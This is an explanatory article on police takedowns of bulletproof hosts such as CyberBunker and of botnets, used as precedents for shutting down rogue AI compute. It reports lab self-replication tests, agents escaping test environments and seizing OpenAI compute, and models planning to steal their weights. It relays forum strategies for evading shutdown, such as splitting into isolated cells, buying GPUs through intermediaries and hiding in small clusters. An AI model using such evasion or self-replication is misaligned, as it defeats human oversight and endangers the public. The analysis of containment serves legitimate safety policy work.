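# Police takedowns of bulletproof hosting and botnets as precedents for disabling rogue AI compute

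## What bulletproof hosts, botnets and rogue compute are

A takedown is an operation that stops criminals from using their online infrastructure. Police may seize the machines, redirect their traffic, remove malicious software from infected computers, or have a network's connection to the internet cut. For about two decades, police forces, mostly in Europe and North America, have used takedowns against bulletproof hosts, which are companies that rent servers to criminals and promise to keep the servers online, and against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Well-known examples include CyberBunker, a bulletproof host in a former NATO bunker in Germany, and the botnets Emotet and Qakbot.

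Writers on AI risk are interested in this record because an AI system outside human control would also need machines to run on, and somebody would have to switch them off. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents (AI models that take actions on a computer by themselves) might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also warned that a botnet of such agents could do billions of dollars of damage, as Ortutay reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). Writers disagree about how much police experience with criminals applies to such a case.

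### Bulletproof hosting

Websites and online services run on servers, computers that answer requests from other computers, and most people rent them from a hosting company. An ordinary hosting company acts on complaints about its customers and removes those who send spam or run frauds. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers with a promise to ignore abuse complaints and resist police requests. Some of them respond to police requests with burdensome demands for documents rather than refusing outright, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide by nine security and law-enforcement agencies from six countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

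Bulletproof hosts come in two kinds, depending on who owns the equipment. Every machine on the internet needs an IP address, the number to which other machines send data, and networks hold these numbers in blocks. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) calls a host "monolithic" if it holds its own block of addresses, and its example is CyberBunker, which also had its own building. Complaints about spam and fraud pile up against a monolithic host's addresses year after year, so blocklists tend to expose it. The host also depends on upstream providers, the larger networks that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, and these may end the contract when the complaints reach them. Researchers have used frequent changes of upstream provider as a sign of a bulletproof host.

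The other kind, which Kopp and colleagues call "agile", owns little or no infrastructure. It rents servers from ordinary hosting companies and sublets them to criminals. MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018, worked this way. CISA and its partners say that reselling is growing, that some of the resold capacity is stolen, and that the hosting companies may not know what they are hosting. A reseller can spread its customers over many networks, so that they make up a small part of each one. A defender who blocks a whole network to stop them also blocks its legitimate customers.

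Either kind can also change its autonomous system number, which identifies its network to other networks and which many defensive filters rely on. A bulletproof host can request a new number, receive it within two to five business days, and move the same addresses to it. Filters on the old number then no longer catch traffic from those addresses.

A bulletproof host that runs its own data centre gives police a single site to raid, but its operator will not cooperate. A reseller rents its servers from ordinary companies, many of which would cut it off if someone showed them what it was doing. Police dealing with a reseller therefore rely more on investigation than on raids.

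### Botnets

A botnet is a group of infected computers that one operator controls remotely without their owners' knowledge.

Suppose the operator wants to take a shop's website offline. He sends the order from his own computer, usually through relays that hide his address, to a command-and-control server, which passes orders to the infected computers. He has good reason to rent this server from a bulletproof host, since an ordinary company would probably close it after the first well-founded complaint. The malicious software on each infected computer holds a list of IP addresses or domain names (such as example.org), which the internet's directory translates into IP addresses. At intervals, it contacts the entries on that list and fetches any waiting order. The infected computer normally starts the connection because home routers tend to block incoming connections and an outgoing request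 resembles ordinary web browsing. Thousands of computers then send traffic to the shop's website until it can no longer answer real customers. This is a denial-of-service attack, and a booter is a website that sells such attacks to people without their own botnet.

Control traffic can be detectable even when nobody can read its contents. Kopp and colleagues examined web traffic leaving CyberBunker in the summer of 2019 and found an unusual number of packets of 200 to 300 bytes, a size uncommon at two other large hosting companies. The packets went to about 400 small blocks of addresses that may have included infected machines.

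Some botnets don't depend on a central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers pass orders to one another, so taking any one of them offline does little to disrupt the network.

The infected computers need not be powerful either. The Mirai botnet consisted of home routers, internet-connected cameras and similar devices. In 2016 its operators aimed at Sony's PlayStation Network but also hit Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's directory, and many users could not reach Amazon, PayPal or Reddit. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote the main academic study of Mirai, told Engadget that researchers had not previously thought such devices useful to an attacker (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*).

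### The tools of a takedown

Each tool acts at a particular point between the operator and the infected computer, and leaves the other points standing.

Seizing hardware removes the server and everything stored on it. On 12 November 2025, Dutch police took about 250 physical servers from data centres in The Hague and Zoetermeer, heise reported in *Bulletproof Hosting Providers Targeted by Law Enforcement*. These ran thousands of virtual servers, which are simulated computers that share a physical machine and can be rented to different customers. One raid can therefore shut down many criminal services at once, and the disks may hold evidence about the customers. But it doesn't affect copies that customers keep elsewhere, and computers already infected stay infected.

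When police seize a domain, they take over the name that leads to a server, but the server keeps running. The registry for an ending such as .com transfers the name to the police, usually under a court order. Infected computers that get their orders from the criminal's server can then no longer find it by that name. They may still find it if their software also contains a numerical address or a second name in another country's registry.

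Police often combine domain seizure with a sinkhole, a server run by police or researchers that receives a botnet's redirected traffic. The infected computers then connect to the sinkhole instead of the operator's server, so the operator loses control of them. Police also get a list of addresses they can use to warn the owners. The malicious software stays on the computers, however, and an operator who still has another channel to it can direct them to a new server.

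Once police control the channel through which a botnet receives its orders, they can send an uninstaller, which is an order that deletes or disables the malicious software. It is the only tool here that removes the infection itself. But it changes the computers of people who have committed no crime, many of them abroad, so it raises legal questions that a sinkhole mostly avoids. Unless the owner fixes the weakness that let the infection in, another criminal can use it the next day.

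Cutting a host off from its upstream networks removes its connectivity but leaves its machines, data and staff in place. This tactic suits owner-operated hosts better than resellers, whose upstream networks also serve other customers. It lasts only until another network agrees to carry the host's traffic. CISA and its partners propose a common code under which internet providers would block a bad network's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days. The providers would ask the network or its upstream provider to confirm that the abusive customers have gone, and repeat the block if nothing has happened.

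Sanctions target a host's money and business partners, but do not immediately stop its servers. Governments use them when the servers and their operators are in a country whose police will not act. In the week after the Dutch raid, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced sanctions that named Media Land, a bulletproof host based in Russia, along with Hypercore and Aeza Group. Their assets in the United States must be frozen, and financial institutions that work with them risk sanctions themselves, heise reported.

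### Rogue compute

Rogue compute means machines on which an AI system runs outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to stop it. The definition does not depend on whose goals the system pursues, although much of the dispute over "rogue AI" in 2026 has been about goals. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay, held that the agents in that summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the testing environments were badly secured. He may well be right, but an agent carrying out a task a human gave it would still be running on rogue compute if nobody entitled to stop it could do so.

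The machines run a trained model, which consists of its weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers, and a system would have to copy them out before it could run elsewhere. Rogue replication is the scenario in which an AI system, without human control, copies itself to more machines that it pays for or takes over. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has analysed this scenario in detail.

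An agent can also run without its own copy of the model weights. The program that directs it may run on one machine and rely on a model hosted by a cloud company for each step of its reasoning, and the company can close the account. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) expect this arrangement to matter more as AI capability depends more on heavy computation while a model is running. They point out that few companies offer the strongest models this way.

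Where the machines stand makes a great difference to anyone trying to stop them, and three cases need separating.

An AI may run unauthorised inside its developer's own data centres. METR calls this a rogue deployment, "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness agents could achieve to grow substantially within months. These findings call for some caution because the companies could redact what they had disclosed and withdraw without notice, though METR judged that no unflagged redaction was important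 to its conclusions. Because the developer owns the building, it can cut the power, and police would have little to do unless the company could not find the agents or would not stop them.

An AI that runs on rented servers opens an account with a cloud company, pays, and installs itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the necessary skills with a set of tests named RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of the time were good at obtaining computing power, for example at finding their way through a cloud provider's ordering pages, but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results may not apply to current models. An honest cloud company can delete the account once it finds out, but a bulletproof host would treat the AI like any other customer.

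Hijacked or privately held hardware includes home computers, small firms' servers and household devices that no cloud company oversees. An AI that hijacked such machines would have something much like a botnet. In a laboratory test of the steps this requires, models had to hack into a machine and copy themselves there. Within twelve months, end-to-end success rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Experts who spoke to the magazine still thought it too soon to panic.

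A study Anthropic published on 12 October 2026 suggests how capable such a network would be. Its researchers used cheap Android television boxes with 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) did not fit on one box, so they spread it across fifteen, the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz reported in *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026). The model then produced less than half a token, or word fragment, per second, according to ynet's *כמו וירוס* ("Like a Virus"), an Israeli report on the study. Only one model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole cycle from break-in to next copy, and it did so on emulated devices whose debugging port required no password. Anthropic estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, a large botnet that infected similar boxes, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model but would have the combined computing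 power of at most about 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used in data centres.

A model copied across hundreds of weak devices has little computing power, but ynet described the worry that it would have no central server to switch off, whereas botnets with central command servers can be located and disconnected. Bailey, the Mirai researcher, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to arrive, but that the demonstration did not convince him because the break-in it used was trivial. He sees AI taking over the manual work of adapting botnets to new devices, which would change the economics between attackers and defenders.

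A person who willingly hosts such a system on his own computer is a borderline case, because he could switch it off, but police would still have to find him and make him do it.

As of December 2026, nobody had publicly documented an AI system that kept itself running against an effort to shut it down. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June that there was no confirmed real-world incident they could check their methods against. Several incidents that came to light that summer all happened during tests of hacking ability. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* sorts them by how the models reached the internet. In some cases an outside testing firm had connected the models by mistake, and in another the UK's AI Security Institute had done so on purpose. Only the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had broken out of their test environment.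 In October, Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still listed full escape as something that had not happened.

The strongest claim to the contrary comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In November he said that the agents which broke into Hugging Face had come back and taken control of "a big chunk" of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, as Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*. If that is accurate, it was rogue compute inside a developer's data centre for as long as nobody at OpenAI could direct the agents. It does not show that a system can hold out against attempts to remove it. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, so for at least part of that time the agents kept going because nobody had noticed them. Slow detection also makes the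 absence of known cases weaker evidence that there have been none. In the incidents that Transformer reviewed, detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months.

### Four measures

Takedowns differ so much in their targets that comparing them takes some common yardsticks. Four will serve.

Lead time runs from the start of an investigation to the day the infrastructure is disabled. It excludes the time before anyone started looking, which was about eight days for OpenAI in the Hugging Face case. Published accounts do not always give enough information to calculate lead time. The host that Dutch police raided in November 2025 had appeared in more than 80 cybercrime investigations since 2022, but investigating a host's customer does not count as investigating the host, so the lead time for that raid could be anything up to nearly four years.

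The length of the action is the time from the first seizure or redirection to the last. It is often hours or days, even when the lead time is years, so mistaking it for the lead time makes police look much faster than they are.

A state counts as involved if its authorities took part in the operation, whether by seizing machines or supplying evidence. The number of states involved is a rough measure of how much agreement the operation needed.

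Downtime is the time between the disabling of a service and its observed return. It needs to be considered alongside displacement, the move of customers, operators or infected machines to another service after a takedown. If a bulletproof host never reopens but its customers rent from a competitor a week later, the host's downtime never ends, while the customers' services are down for only a week.

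## Three views of what police takedowns show

Most people who bring up police takedowns in arguments about rogue AI give botnets or hackers only a sentence or two in a blog post, forum comment or interview, and rest most of their case on other grounds. Some find the police record encouraging, some find it discouraging, and others think we can learn little from it either way because criminals are a poor guide to what an AI would do.

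### The encouraging view

Much of the argument goes back to May 2024, when Segerie, of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, published *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. Segerie thought a rogue AI that could copy itself and change itself to escape detection might become impossible to remove. A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, replied that this was "just not a very compelling threat model". Other users later quoted the reply in discussions of how to shut down an escaped model.

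The encouraging view starts from the fact that computation needs machines, which are located in some state's jurisdiction. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, makes a forceful version of this argument. According to CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), he said that the leading companies' models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers". Because these exist almost only in data centres, he saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run in the wild.

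That conclusion is stronger than the premise supports, because a model that can run only in a data centre might still rent space in one under a false name. Tait's point does give the police a short list of places to look, each with an owner, a power bill and an address, but it covers only the largest models. Anthropic's experiment with television boxes showed that a smaller model can run, very slowly, on household devices.

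The next premise is that the authorities have done this sort of work before. One LessWrong user doubted that staff at the cloud company Amazon Web Services would do anything about an escaped model if a human had signed for the account. But the user thought the National Security Agency or US Cyber Command probably would, since they had dealt with botnets and foreign hackers for decades. This is about the most direct appeal to the record that anyone makes, but it is a single remark. It is also about an intelligence agency and a military command whose operations are mostly secret, so the public history of police takedowns supports it only indirectly.

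The commenter who replied to Segerie relied more on the difficulties an escaped AI would face. It would have to operate "at the fringes of human society", fighting off attempts to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, with far less computing power. If it grew large enough to spend large sums of money, it would have to fool the police and everyone else who takes an interest in such sums.

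An AI that stays small enough to escape notice can't do much, and one that grows has more machines, payments and counterparties that somebody could notice. In another exchange on the forum, a user argued that rogue AIs become easier to detect as they do more work. The same user thought that crimes committed by AIs would be hard to stop but that their purchases of computing power would be relatively easy to stop. Criminals who rent servers face a similar problem, which is one reason they use bulletproof hosts.

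Authorities and private companies can also target an AI's money. A user in the discussion of the Amazon example pointed out that card companies have pushed app stores and websites into removing legal sexual material. If Visa and Mastercard refused to deal with an AI's business, the companies that depend on them would probably follow. The user also thought that an AI running entirely on one cloud service would have a single point of failure, and that a dangerous AI would need human collaborators or backup copies on consumer hardware.

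Another reply to Segerie adds an economic argument, though it was meant as a warning. An AI that supports itself by selling services has to charge more than its computing costs. Long before any AI can do this alone, companies will run AI agents that do nearly the same thing for a human owner. Competition among those companies would push down the price of the work, or push up the price of computing, until a rogue AI could make little profit. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that lives by theft.

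Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, puts the burden of proof on those who predict such attacks. Amodei's warning of a botnet that takes over the internet "is not a credible warning", he wrote, because Amodei did not explain how the attack would work, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement. CyberScoop quotes him among several security specialists who think familiar controls can handle most of the danger. Martin's criticism is fair for a short passage in an essay, but a good explanation may still exist, and other writers have tried to supply one.

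The reply to Segerie is also more limited than it first looks. The commenter conceded that superintelligent systems could do all of these things and that their escape "would be pretty terrible". The commenter claimed only that models of roughly human ability or slightly above it would stay weak, not that the police would remove every copy. The commenter was more worried about misaligned models (models whose goals conflict with what people intended) that companies deliberately deploy and trust with sensitive work.

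In replies on the forum, one person put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at around 60%, and thought the arguments could not justify more than about 70%. Another suggested that an AI that steals computing power might end up with more of it than law-abiding companies have. This seems doubtful if most of what it steals is weak household equipment like the television boxes in Anthropic's study. Segerie replied that an AI whose only aim was to copy itself would only need to cover its own costs, not keep up with anyone else.

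### The discouraging view

METR set out the pessimistic case in its 2024 post on rogue replication. It argued that the authorities could not practically shut down AIs that had expert security skills and ran themselves on hidden clusters of machines. METR's researchers disagreed about how likely rogue AIs were to reach a large scale.

The 2024 post matters more as part of the argument's history than as evidence, because no model at the time had shown the skills it assumed and no one had tried to find such a cluster. Models have since copied themselves between computers in laboratory tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covers a different case, in which agents run without authorisation inside their developer's own data centres. But optimists still have to answer the post's central claim that skilled operators who spread out and hide can outlast the police.

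A LessWrong user who found this plausible reasoned that such AIs, assuming they had money, would need to obtain graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI), set them up, keep them running, and evade the people looking for them.

This user thought getting the chips would not be very hard. Many gaming and data-centre GPUs are in circulation with nobody tracking them, and many sellers and rental companies barely check who their customers are. AIs could recruit people to buy cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or set up fake start-ups to place orders. If the United States and its allies began to confiscate gaming cards, other countries could keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI developers who resented the stricter ones. Another participant said they had rented three machines the week before, each with eight H100 chips, without any identity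 check.

The AIs could look for data centres whose operators ask few questions, as customers of bulletproof hosts do. If governments closed those off, the AIs could set up small clusters in ordinary office buildings, where the user thought the power use would be too low to draw attention.

In the last step, the one that bears on takedowns, the AIs could divide themselves into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security practices, so that a mistake that exposes one cell does not expose the rest. The user compared the AIs to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have been very difficult to eliminate fully even when governments spend heavily on it.

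The comparison is partly sound, because police often get from one criminal server to the next through evidence on the disks, shared passwords, or a customer who talks. They couldn't do this with cells that share nothing. Human groups find it hard to maintain that separation. It is unclear whether AIs would do better, and copies of a single model might well repeat the same mistakes, which would give investigators a pattern to search for.

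The user claimed only that AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. The user did not claim that rogue AIs would control even 5% of the world's GPUs, or that they could take over. This is compatible with most of the encouraging view, because a network can be small, poor and constantly harassed and still survive. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how many copies would remain and partly about how much they would matter.

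Segerie argued that eradicating a rogue AI would be far too costly because "it only needs to persist in one place to spread again". People would already have shared the original model over peer-to-peer networks, where nobody can delete it, and an AI could hibernate on private computers until a search ended. He also rejected shutting down the internet, because the world's logistics depend on it and cities would eventually starve. He allowed that early versions might be dumb enough for people to stop if they caused enough disruption. His concern was AIs that could hide, adapt and resist shutdown, and he gave a 60% probability that these would set off a gradual and irreversible loss of human control.

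People outside the forum have made similar claims. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that humans could not "unplug" the most advanced models after deployment because a model would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, told Ortutay about a less dramatic route. An AI trying to get around its rules could run at a cloud company, either paying for itself or using the account of a customer who hadn't noticed. It could then hack more hardware or obtain money such as Bitcoin. The cloud company could still turn it off once it found out, so Aguirre's claim that nobody could do so goes too far.

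The pessimists expect delay to work against the authorities. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which participants, including AI researchers and former government officials, faced an AI that had plainly gone rogue. They agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but this took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the participants largely agreed at the end that it would find a way to expand its power again. The exercise is evidence of what the participants believed, but it did not test whether a hidden AI could recover. They also assumed a superintelligence, which even the optimists on LessWrong would not expect police to handle. The months of delay are more realistic, because international police operations also take time to arrange.

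Some of the policy literature distinguishes AI systems by the kind of machine they run on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres. If many copies ran on consumer hardware or a botnet, tracking them down "could be very difficult or effectively impossible". An optimist and a pessimist could both accept this, which suggests that they disagree partly about where a rogue AI would run.

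Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, goes further into what would follow a seizure. He separates containment, which denies an AI the infrastructure it needs, from threat neutralization, which removes the AI before the authorities lift their restrictions. If they skip neutralization, the AI can use the infrastructure again once the restrictions end. He expects neutralization to be the harder step when the AI is adversarial, since it may have left dormant copies on scattered devices. Police face a similar problem after sinkholing a botnet, because the malware remains on the infected machines.

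Gruetzemacher considers remedies that go well beyond any police operation against criminals. At the middle of his three levels of severity, governments would split up or shut down networks, deny the AI computing power, and coordinate their response internationally. At the top level, they would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent an outcome from which humanity could not recover. He still thinks many such incidents would be "extremely costly" to end rather than impossible, and he wants governments to prepare now to reduce that cost.

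Some people doubt that a rogue AI would be shut down even in a data centre, which is the easy case. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that companies do not like to turn off their sources of revenue. It says that when companies saw their models plan to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident. This is an objection to relying on voluntary shutdown. Police with a warrant do not need the owner's consent, which the owners of bulletproof hosts have never given.

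### The view that criminals are a poor guide

Takedowns begin with a crime. Someone complains of fraud or extortion, investigators trace it to a server, and a judge lets them take the server. A LessWrong user asked what would happen if there were no crime, but someone knew that an escaped model was running on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's administrators might agree that it would be nice to shut the model down, but the user did not know whether they had the legal right to, or what they could do if the account's owner was cooperating with the AI. Another user said Amazon would give close attention to a customer with unpaid bills, and less to a complaint that a paying customer was really an escaped AI. A third thought an AI might legally own and run a company with no human members and rent computing through it.

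The replies narrowed the problem to an AI that behaves like an honest company. If an AI hacks or trades on inside information, the police have an ordinary criminal case, and if it threatens national security, the government will find a way to act. Amazon could still close an honest AI's account, since a cloud company can decline a customer for reasons unrelated to crime. If the model had escaped from an AI company, that company might have legal remedies, and one user suggested that a copyright claim over the training material might be enough to get the servers seized. There would be fewer legal options if the developer had published the model's weights, because the model would not have escaped from anyone.

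Break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 raised a related difficulty, because hacking law assumes a human hacker. AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that some legal experts expect criminal investigations of the break-ins to face an extremely high burden, because the models acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack other networks. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. But this gap in the law would hamper prosecutions more than takedowns, since police can disable a server without convicting anyone if they can show that someone is using it for a crime.

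Speed is a more serious reason to doubt the comparison. Gruetzemacher notes that some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Police can spend months or years building a case against a botnet because it will usually still be there. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had finished before OpenAI noticed anything. One LessWrong user thought that any AI able to handle companies, contracts and concealment by itself would be so capable that it would already be too late to stop it. If so, even an excellent police record would be irrelevant. Another user granted that if AI ability rose very fast, the first dangerous rogue AI would probably also be the last, but gave some weight to a slower path. On that path, early rogue systems would be dangerous but still have weaknesses that people could exploit, so police experience could matter.

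*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that relying on an off switch assumes people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Takedowns of criminal infrastructure usually meet the last condition. When police unplug a server that sends fraudulent emails, few people other than its customers lose a service. Switching off an AI that helped run a hospital or a payment system could harm many more people, and it might not reverse what other people and systems had already done with the AI's output.

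### Who would do it

People in all three camps complain that no agency seems to be responsible for shutting down a rogue AI. One LessWrong user asked which agency would do it and had found little earlier discussion, especially of the legal side. The user's best guess was a cybercrime unit in the US Department of Defense. The UK's AI Security Institute seemed to the user the most aware of the problem, but the user did not think it was equipped to pursue an AI across borders. The user wanted the responsible agency to practise with simulated shutdowns.

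Researchers have since begun to fill the gap with proposed frameworks and exercises. Gruetzemacher lists several frameworks for responding to a loss of control, most of them from 2025 and 2026, but still finds very little work on what to do after an AI has begun to operate outside human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet-level officials, and had to recommend a response to the president. In September 2026, President Trump announced plans to appoint an AI "czar" and a task force, while resisting calls for greater oversight, according to AP.

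Police have managed to act against criminals without a single responsible body. A unit or prosecutor in one country takes up a case because somebody has broken that country's law, then asks others for help. The same could happen with an AI that commits fraud or breaks into computers. The lack of an assigned agency would cause the most trouble if the AI had committed no obvious crime, or if one office didn't have time to persuade the others.

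### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about AI systems that do not exist yet, and police records cannot settle that part. But the views also differ on five questions of fact, four about past takedowns and one about the machines an AI would use.

Optimists assume that police can enter a site whose owner has prepared to keep them out. Many pessimists would agree about an ordinary data centre, but they would still want to know how long it takes, since a system that can copy itself could do so before police get in.

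A network spread over many countries is harder for police to take down. If the argument about cells is right, police will seize some of the machines and miss others. The argument is weaker if police have disabled whole botnets in one coordinated action, though it would still hold if those botnets depended on a few central servers.

The optimists' case depends on most governments acting on one another's requests, and a few refusals would be enough to support the pessimists' case. Gruetzemacher expects that rooting out an entrenched AI would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty, and the user who described the cells expected some countries to keep their rules loose.

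How often and how soon criminal services return after a seizure also matters. Frequent returns from a surviving backup or a few operators still at large would support Segerie's view that one remaining copy is enough. Services that come back smaller, poorer and under constant pressure would instead fit the view that a rogue AI would survive only at the margins.

Police takedowns are a guide to disabling rogue AI only as far as the AI's computing resembles a criminal's servers. An AI that needs data-centre chips would be easier to find than most criminals, who can work from any cheap rented machine. But an AI that runs on ordinary computers, pays its bills and breaks no law might leave the police with no trail to follow and no reason to investigate.

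## Can police close a fortified site, and how long does it take? The CyberBunker case

German police shut down CyberBunker in a single day in September 2019, after an investigation of about five years. Its operators kept their servers underground in a former NATO bunker and had promised customers that neither an earthquake nor a government would take them offline.

### From a Dutch bunker to a German one

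The business began in the Netherlands, where, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2023), its founder ran a data centre in another former NATO bunker from about 2000. Published German rulings omit defendants' names, but the journalist Brian Krebs identifies him as Herman Johan Xennt (Krebs on Security, 2019).

In 2002 firefighters called to a fire in the Dutch bunker found an ecstasy laboratory. Guido Blaauw, whose company bought the building from Xennt in 2011, told Krebs that the authorities never charged anyone over the laboratory but refused Xennt and his partners a business licence the year after the fire. They carried on from Amsterdam, and Blaauw said they told customers for 11 years that the servers were in an ultra-secure bunker when none were. He is the only source for most of this, but the judges found that the group still had servers in the Netherlands in 2013,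 two years after it sold the bunker there. For at least those two years, customers were paying for a bunker that did not hold their data.

In June 2013 a Dutch foundation chaired by Xennt bought a second bunker from the German state. It stands above Traben-Trarbach, a town of about 6,000 people on the Mosel, on 13 hectares that the German army had used until 2012. The army had built it in the mid-1970s to withstand a nuclear attack, with concrete walls 31 inches thick, an air lock, an emergency power supply and more than a million litres of drinking water, according to the New Yorker article *The Cold War Bunker That Became Home to a Dark-Web Empire* (2020). The group ordered a fast internet connection and gradually moved its Dutch servers there, until all its machines were at this one site in Germany.

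They did not hide the building. In January 2014 they founded a local company that advertised server space in a nuclear bunker, though the judges could not establish that it ever rented any out through its own website. The mayor, who had worked in the bunker as a programmer when the army used it, phoned Xennt and asked to visit. He told the German broadcaster DW that he went twice and could look behind every door (*Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground*, 2020). Xennt promised the town at least 80 jobs, but they never came.

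The group concealed the link between this building and the CyberBunker brand. The CyberBunker website suggested that the data centre was still in the Netherlands. Most of the IP addresses were registered to a Dutch letterbox company, so police who looked one up found that company's name.

### How the host kept police away

The BGH ruling describes how the business worked. Customers ordered by email, from any address, without giving a name or signing a contract. More than 90% of payments came in Bitcoin, and the group gave discounts for anonymous payment. The group would host anything except child abuse images and terrorism, though some customers used the servers for abuse images anyway. Its central promise was the "stay online policy, no matter what!"

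The group set up email addresses for abuse complaints to look like an ordinary host. Staff left about 80% of the complaints unread and ignored most of the others. When they did reply, they used false names and claimed that the abuse would stop. They then sent the customer a message that formally asked him to stop but also promised to try to keep him online whatever he had on the server. They offered him a new IP address or, for a fee, a "stealth service" to hide the one he had.

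CyberBunker answered police enquiries late or not at all. When one enquiry revealed that a customer was running a drug market, Xennt destroyed the server's hard disk. In November 2018 an employee falsely told the authorities that the data they wanted was already gone because the customer had not paid his rent.

None of these defences needed a bunker. A host in an office block could have ignored the same letters and destroyed the same disk.

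In a few cases, after repeated complaints, CyberBunker's staff switched off a customer's server. The judges found that they did this only because they feared that the upstream provider would block some of their addresses or cut off the whole site. In December 2016, Xennt shut down servers at once after a complaint that a customer was using them to control a botnet. The judges gave no reason for that decision, but fear of the upstream provider would explain it.

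The largest known customer was Wall Street Market, a darknet market, which is an online shop reachable only through software that hides the locations of the site and its visitors. It rented from the group from October 2016 until May 2019 and was the second-largest darknet market by the end of 2017. The judges counted 239,617 drug sales on it, with a turnover of about €41 million. At the end, its operators paid €3,735 a month in rent and earned between €100,000 and €150,000 a month in commission. Rent was therefore less than 4% of their commission, and they could easily have afforded a more expensive host.

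Xennt earned much less. The judges traced about €1.03 million in server rent to his bank account for January 2014 to July 2018.

Other customers depended little on the bunker. The operators of Fraudsters, a forum for forged papers, counterfeit money and drugs, regularly changed hosts, sometimes daily, to cover their tracks. They rented from CyberBunker for three separate periods between August 2016 and March 2017.

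### Five years of investigation

DW reported in 2020 that the raid had been in preparation for five years, and in 2021 that it followed a five-year investigation (*German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub*). This puts the start in about 2014, roughly a year after the group bought the site.

The judges had to establish what each defendant knew and when, so their findings record several points at which the authorities came into contact with the host, though they are not a history of the investigation. In October 2014 Dutch investigators closed Cannabis Road, a drug market that had rented space since January. In 2017 police asked about two websites that sold synthetic drugs, and the group kept both online. The enquiry that led Xennt to destroy a disk had arrived by early 2018. That March the group was joined by a native German speaker whose jobs included helping to answer official enquiries,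 so German authorities were presumably sending them by then. On 2 May 2019, almost five months before the raid on the bunker, investigators seized servers that had hosted Wall Street Market.

Police also planted a gardener and a cleaner on the site, according to officers and prosecutors interviewed for a 2023 Netflix documentary. The claim is third-hand, from a Wikipedia entry quoted in gavans's *a quick note on the so called cyberbunker*. If the claim is right, police spent part of the five years on surveillance that might not have been possible at a better-hidden or unstaffed site.

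The law accounts for much of the delay. In Germany a host is not liable for what customers store on its servers unless it knows about it. Prosecutors therefore had to prove what the operators knew, and the operators had set up their business to know as little as possible. DW reported that Jürgen Brauer, a senior prosecutor in Koblenz, said after the raid that German prosecutors would for the first time charge the people who made online crimes possible, rather than the shops or marketplaces themselves.

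An official enquiry about a particular website gave the operators the knowledge that made them liable if they kept hosting the site, but it also warned them in time to destroy evidence.

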